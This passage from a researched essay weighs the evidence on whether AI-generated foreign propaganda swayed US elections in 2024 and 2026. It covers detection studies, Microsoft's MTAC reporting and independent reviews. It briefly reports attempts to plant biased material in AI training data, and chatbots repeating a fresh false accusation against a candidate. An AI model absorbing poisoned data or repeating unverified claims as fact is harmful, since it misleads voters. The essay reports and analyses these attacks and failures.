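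The claim about fear and breaking news has little experimental support so far. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, tried to influence the emotions of 47 listeners before they marked the synthetic parts of recordings, and found no overall effect on accuracy. Gohsen and colleagues gave 30 people a simple memory task while they listened to cloned newsreaders, which did not generally make them worse at detecting the fakes. Both samples were small, and a mild distraction in a laboratory is very different from a disaster or a disputed election.

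These studies tested people individually, so they can't show how much a crowd would have helped. To separate the effect of sound from the effect of private delivery, researchers would need to send audio and video fakes to some people by phone or direct message and show the same fakes to others in a public feed with comments.

### Whether better video has changed the ranking

Watts ranked audio above video when synthetic video was still unconvincing. By 2026, many AI-generated scenes had become convincing. In *Synthetic Realities (2026)*, 87 people judged 36 clips, half real and half made with current tools such as Google's Veo 3. They recognised 79% of the fakes that animated a still image but only 43% of those generated from a text description, which is worse than guessing. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events? (2026)*, three reviewers judged each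 of more than 16,000 AI-generated videos of events such as disasters. They were right 60.3% of the time, with "uncertain" answers counted as misses.

| Study | Fakes | Share recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Voice clones of strangers | 60.8% |
| Müller and Choong | Voices from commercial services | 61.3% |
| *Synthetic Realities* | Video generated from text | 43% |
| *Synthetic Realities* | Video animated from a still image | 79% |
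| *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* | Video of crisis events | 60.3% |

These percentages come from tests with different people, materials and instructions, so small differences mean little. Still, nothing in them suggests that fake audio is now harder to recognise than fake video. Even before the newest video tools, fake audio was not always harder to detect. Müller and Choong cite a review of 56 studies in which people detected audio fakes better than other kinds, at 62%.

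The comparison weakens Watts's ranking but does not quite reverse it. The video studies used historical scenes, film clips, landscapes and disasters, and a flood is easier to fake convincingly than a candidate whom voters have watched for years. But the argument that viewers can spot fake video has become much weaker, and the experiment with the actor's voice suggests that a good enough picture could make a fake more persuasive than sound alone. Audio's remaining advantages are that it is cheap and that anyone with a phone number can send it to one person at a time.

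## What "less impact" means and whether the evidence supports it

Microsoft's 2024 election reports used "impact" loosely. It can mean that propagandists use AI, that many people see what they make, that viewers believe it, or that it leads some of them to vote differently or not vote. Propaganda can have one kind of impact without another. The zombie video "Hold the Line" can hardly have deceived anyone, but it might still have made some viewers angrier about the border.

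MTAC had evidence about use, reach and deception, but none about votes:

| Sense of impact | MTAC's evidence in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Use | A log of hundreds of cases |
| Reach | View counts for some prominent items |
| Deception | Analysts' judgement that AI content rarely fooled an audience |
| Changed votes | None |

In its October 2024 comparison of traditional techniques with AI, Microsoft listed "impact" and "reach" as if they were separate findings, but it supported both with counts of views and impressions. Watts went a little further at the Billington summit, where Breaking Defense reported him saying that the Russians had gone back to their "greatest hits" and adding "and it works". MTAC's figures support the much weaker claim that people watched some of the Russian videos.

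Measuring the effect on votes would be difficult for anyone. A false story about Harris probably spread most among people who already disliked her. If researchers compared viewers with non-viewers, they would find that viewers voted for Trump at a higher rate, even if the story had changed nobody's mind. They would need to know how the same people, or very similar ones, would have voted without seeing the story.

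### From views to votes

Readers who think Watts showed that AI did not matter in 2024 are relying on an argument he never set out in full. It goes roughly like this:

1. Few of the AI items MTAC found reached many people.
2. Those items are a fair sample of the AI content that foreign states produced.
3. An item has to reach many people to affect an election.

If all of this is true, foreign states' AI content had little effect on how Americans voted.

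MTAC's view counts support the claim that few AI items spread widely, at least in public. The counts may be too high. Bloomberg reported in October 2026 that Russian operators were using bots to inflate the views of fake videos, according to Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026). If they also did this in 2024, the AI videos reached even fewer people than the counts suggest. But the same may be true of the staged videos about Harris, and the gap in reach between AI and staged videos, on which much of Watts's case depends, may have been smaller than it looked.

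Reach also limits how many votes an item can change directly. Suppose the Harris "dignity" video drew 50,000 views, each from a different American voter, and changed the vote of 1% of them. That would be 500 votes nationwide. Trump won Wisconsin, the closest state he carried, by about 29,000. Both assumptions are generous, so the video almost certainly didn't decide the election.

The argument is weaker for AI content as a whole. On the same assumptions, a hundred such videos, each with a new audience, would change 50,000 votes, though none would look important on its own. Some fakes also don't need a large audience. A cloned voice that told a few election workers to close their polling places early could do damage without appearing on social media.

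### What the log could miss

It is much harder to establish whether the log is a fair sample, because analysts see least in the private settings that worried Watts most. Outside researchers also have limited data. Mia Hoffmann, quoted in CSET's *AI's Underwhelming Impact on the 2024 Elections*, said it was hard to determine AI's influence on voters partly because technology companies had cut the data they share. Twitter had ended free access to the interface researchers used to collect posts, and Meta had closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following posts on Facebook and Instagram.

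One reply is that a large private campaign would not stay private for long. If one recipient in 1,000 complained to the authorities or a journalist, the 9,581 calls of the Biden robocall would almost certainly lead to at least one complaint, while 200 calls would have only about an 18% chance of doing so (1 − 0.999^200). So analysts probably did not miss a private operation large enough to swing a presidential election, but they could easily have missed several small ones aimed at a county or a single community.

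AI-written text is also easy to miss. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were trying to place almost 100 invented news stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Ahmed (2026) recounted in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the operatives had used ChatGPT to create seven imaginary reporters and write their copy. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the articles seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. If editors couldn't tell the articles were fake, an analyst looking for AI content would probably have taken them for ordinary journalism.

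Watts could reply that he had always considered text the most valuable use of language models. The method was also old, since Russia used a false persona to place articles on independent news sites in 2016, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The Iranian case therefore fits his view that AI helps propagandists do what they already did. But the case is a serious problem for anyone who infers a small impact from the small number of AI items analysts noticed, because analysts would never notice the best AI text and so would never count it.

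AI can also do harm when nothing has been faked. In August 2024, Trump falsely claimed that Harris had used AI to invent the crowd at her Detroit rally, which thousands of people had attended. A log of AI-made content would not include such a claim. Politicians dismissed true reports as fake long before generative AI, so it is hard to say how much the technology added. Still, Müller and Choong found growing suspicion of real recordings, which suggests that the problem may be getting worse. Trump's claim was domestic and so outside Watts's subject, but a foreign state could encourage the same suspicion.

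Microsoft also had a commercial interest in the answer. It sells AI tools and has invested heavily in OpenAI, so it had a reason to play down the harm. But it also sells security services, which gives it a reason to exaggerate threats. By 2025 it was warning loudly about AI propaganda, which would be odd for a company trying to play it down. The conflict of interest doesn't show Watts was wrong, but it makes independent findings more valuable, especially as outsiders can't examine MTAC's log.

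### Independent reviews of 2024

Most independent reviewers also concluded that AI had mattered less than people feared. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed a collection of cases from elections around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. For the deceptive ones, they estimated that someone could have made similar content cheaply without AI, which supports Watts's view that AI was often unnecessary. But journalists had assembled the collection, so, like MTAC's log, it leaves out whatever nobody noticed.

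The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, identified 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes around the British general election of 2024 and 11 around the European Parliament and French elections. It found no clear evidence that they had changed the results. These counts include only viral cases, so they don't measure how much AI content circulated in small groups.

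Herbert Chang and colleagues at Dartmouth College examined 239,526 Instagram images from the American campaign, both AI-made and ordinary, so they could compare the two. Microsoft's published view counts don't allow that comparison. AI images did not attract more engagement simply because they were AI-made, though people used them in popular and often absurd political memes. The study covers mostly domestic material on one platform, but it suggests that the low reach of foreign AI content wasn't only a result of which examples MTAC picked.

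In their Knight Institute essay *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay came closest to addressing whether AI content changed votes. They argued that persuading large numbers of people is difficult with any technology because voters have settled loyalties and pay limited attention to politics, and that more or better fakes do little to change this. Their argument is a good reason to expect a small effect, but they relied on general research about persuasion and didn't measure the effect of foreign AI content in 2024.

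The R Street Institute, an American think tank, called AI's impact on the election "minimal" and credited public awareness, effective detection and Trump's relatively wide margin. The margin explains why AI did not decide the result, but it doesn't show how many votes AI changed. R Street also noted that Trump's clear victory and Harris's quick concession left little opportunity to use fakes to cast doubt on the count. A close election with weeks of recounts would have provided much more opportunity.

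Countermeasures may also have helped. Tuquero (2024) reported in *‘Not the AI election’* that after the New Hampshire robocall, the FCC banned AI-generated voices in robocalls, and 16 states passed laws on AI. It is difficult to know how much these efforts limited AI's impact and how much the weakness of the technology did. If the precautions worked, AI's limited impact in 2024 is a poor reason to drop them.

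In 2025, American intelligence agencies completed a classified review of the 2024 election. According to sources cited in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026), the agencies had no evidence of successful interference by any foreign adversary. The review also concluded that Russia, Iran and China had all run influence campaigns, and that Russia's was the most significant. The official definition of interference excludes propaganda, so the finding doesn't establish whether propaganda, with or without AI, changed anyone's vote.

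### More AI in 2025

Watts does not seem to have given a public verdict on the 2024 election after the vote on 5 November. His assessment dates from before the vote, when he also warned that "this will all change", so it is unclear how long it will hold. MTAC had said that a sophisticated deepfake might appear late in the campaign, but no such deepfake is known to have shaped the result.

Use of AI certainly rose. Microsoft's annual *Digital Defense Report* (2025) charted the cases behind the company's count for July 2025, but press accounts differ on how far that month exceeded July 2024. Klepper (2025) of the Associated Press reported that the count more than doubled, and Zhou (2025) that it more than quadrupled. Both can be true, since a count that more than quadrupled also more than doubled. Part of the increase may come from analysts searching harder or better.

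The report also explains how Microsoft scores the impact of AI content. Analysts consider what is potentially at stake, how far the item reaches and how long it persists across platforms and audiences. This definition is clearer than the one Microsoft gave in its election reports, but it still doesn't include effects on people's beliefs or votes. A high-stakes item could presumably score some points even if few people saw it.

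Microsoft also described a new kind of propagandist, the "AI-first" actor, who relies on AI-generated content rather than older methods. Such actors were moving "from spectacle to saturation", which means publishing so much synthetic material that audiences stop reacting and detection systems can't keep up. Other operators made digital copies of trusted newsreaders or tried to plant biased material in AI training data.

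This departs from Watts's 2024 position that volume alone mattered little. If the aim is to wear people down, the quality of each item matters much less. But a count of samples can't show whether audiences grew tired or voted differently as a result.

### The 2026 midterms

The midterms of 3 November 2026 were the first national American elections after this increase, and Storm-1516 was active again. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516 and thought it was probably AI-generated. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that more than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it.

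In 2024, the group's disputed video about Tim Walz, which made a similar accusation, drew almost six times as many views in under a day. The comparison isn't a fair test of AI, because Walz was running for vice president and X cut the Talarico video's run short. Still, the Talarico video's 850,000 views were far more than the AI-enhanced Harris video drew. If the count is roughly right, AI fakes of candidates were no longer limited to small audiences.

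The morning after the video appeared, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation when NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked about it. This was further from anything Watts had described. AI Overview, which puts a summary above Google's search results, cited pages that did not mention the matter. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council's article and once led the US government's centre on foreign malign influence, argued that a false story has an authority in a chatbot's answer that it lacks in a social media post.

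Brandt thought Storm-1516 might have benefited from the chatbots by accident. When a claim is new, there may be no reliable page that contradicts it, so a chatbot searching for information finds only the claim. Researchers call this a data void. Chatbots handle older falsehoods more easily. According to Ahmed, they consistently rejected well-known election conspiracy theories in tests by the Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York. Watts made a similar point about breaking news, but he was thinking of frightened people, and the problem now extends to the software they consult.

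It is hard to say how many voters received such an answer. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information on the 2026 election. But people see AI summaries in search results without choosing to use a chatbot. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports a survey by a political consultants' foundation in which about two in five voters had received election details that way. Most of them would never have searched for the accusation against Talarico, but to those who did, a false answer could have seemed like independent confirmation of what they had just seen on X.

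Elsewhere, the Russian campaign combined AI with older methods. From early September, AI-made clips on X showed actors and musicians such as Robert De Niro and Cher attacking Democrats. Russian operatives also imitated real news outlets, as they had in 2024, and researchers told NPR that Kremlin-backed groups were renewing familiar tactics. This evidence supports Watts's claim that AI mostly serves existing methods more than it supports his claim that propagandists had gone back to working without AI.

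AI may also have brought in new participants. Matishak reports that officials told Congress the spread of AI tools had allowed a wider range of groups to run influence campaigns, including Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Lebanese militia. Cheaper tools reduce the advantage that Watts thought states had over lone hoaxers, though groups still have to find an audience for the propaganda they produce.

The public record for 2026 is thinner than the one for 2024. Intelligence agencies sometimes issued more than one public statement a week during the 2024 campaign, but officials told Congress before the 2026 midterms that they would release no more declassified warnings. Sources told DiMolfetta (2026) that cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry had also weakened (*Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*). A lack of known cases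 in 2026 would therefore be weaker evidence of inactivity than it was in 2024.

American campaigns were also using far more AI. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated advertisements by October, worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, Xinhua reported. After the vote, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) described Republican strategists who were still learning to use the technology after heavy losses. These advertisements were mostly open and domestic, so they provide little evidence about covert foreign fakes. But they do suggest that money and better tools are not enough to make AI content persuasive.

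Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his race, though the fakes may have lost him votes.
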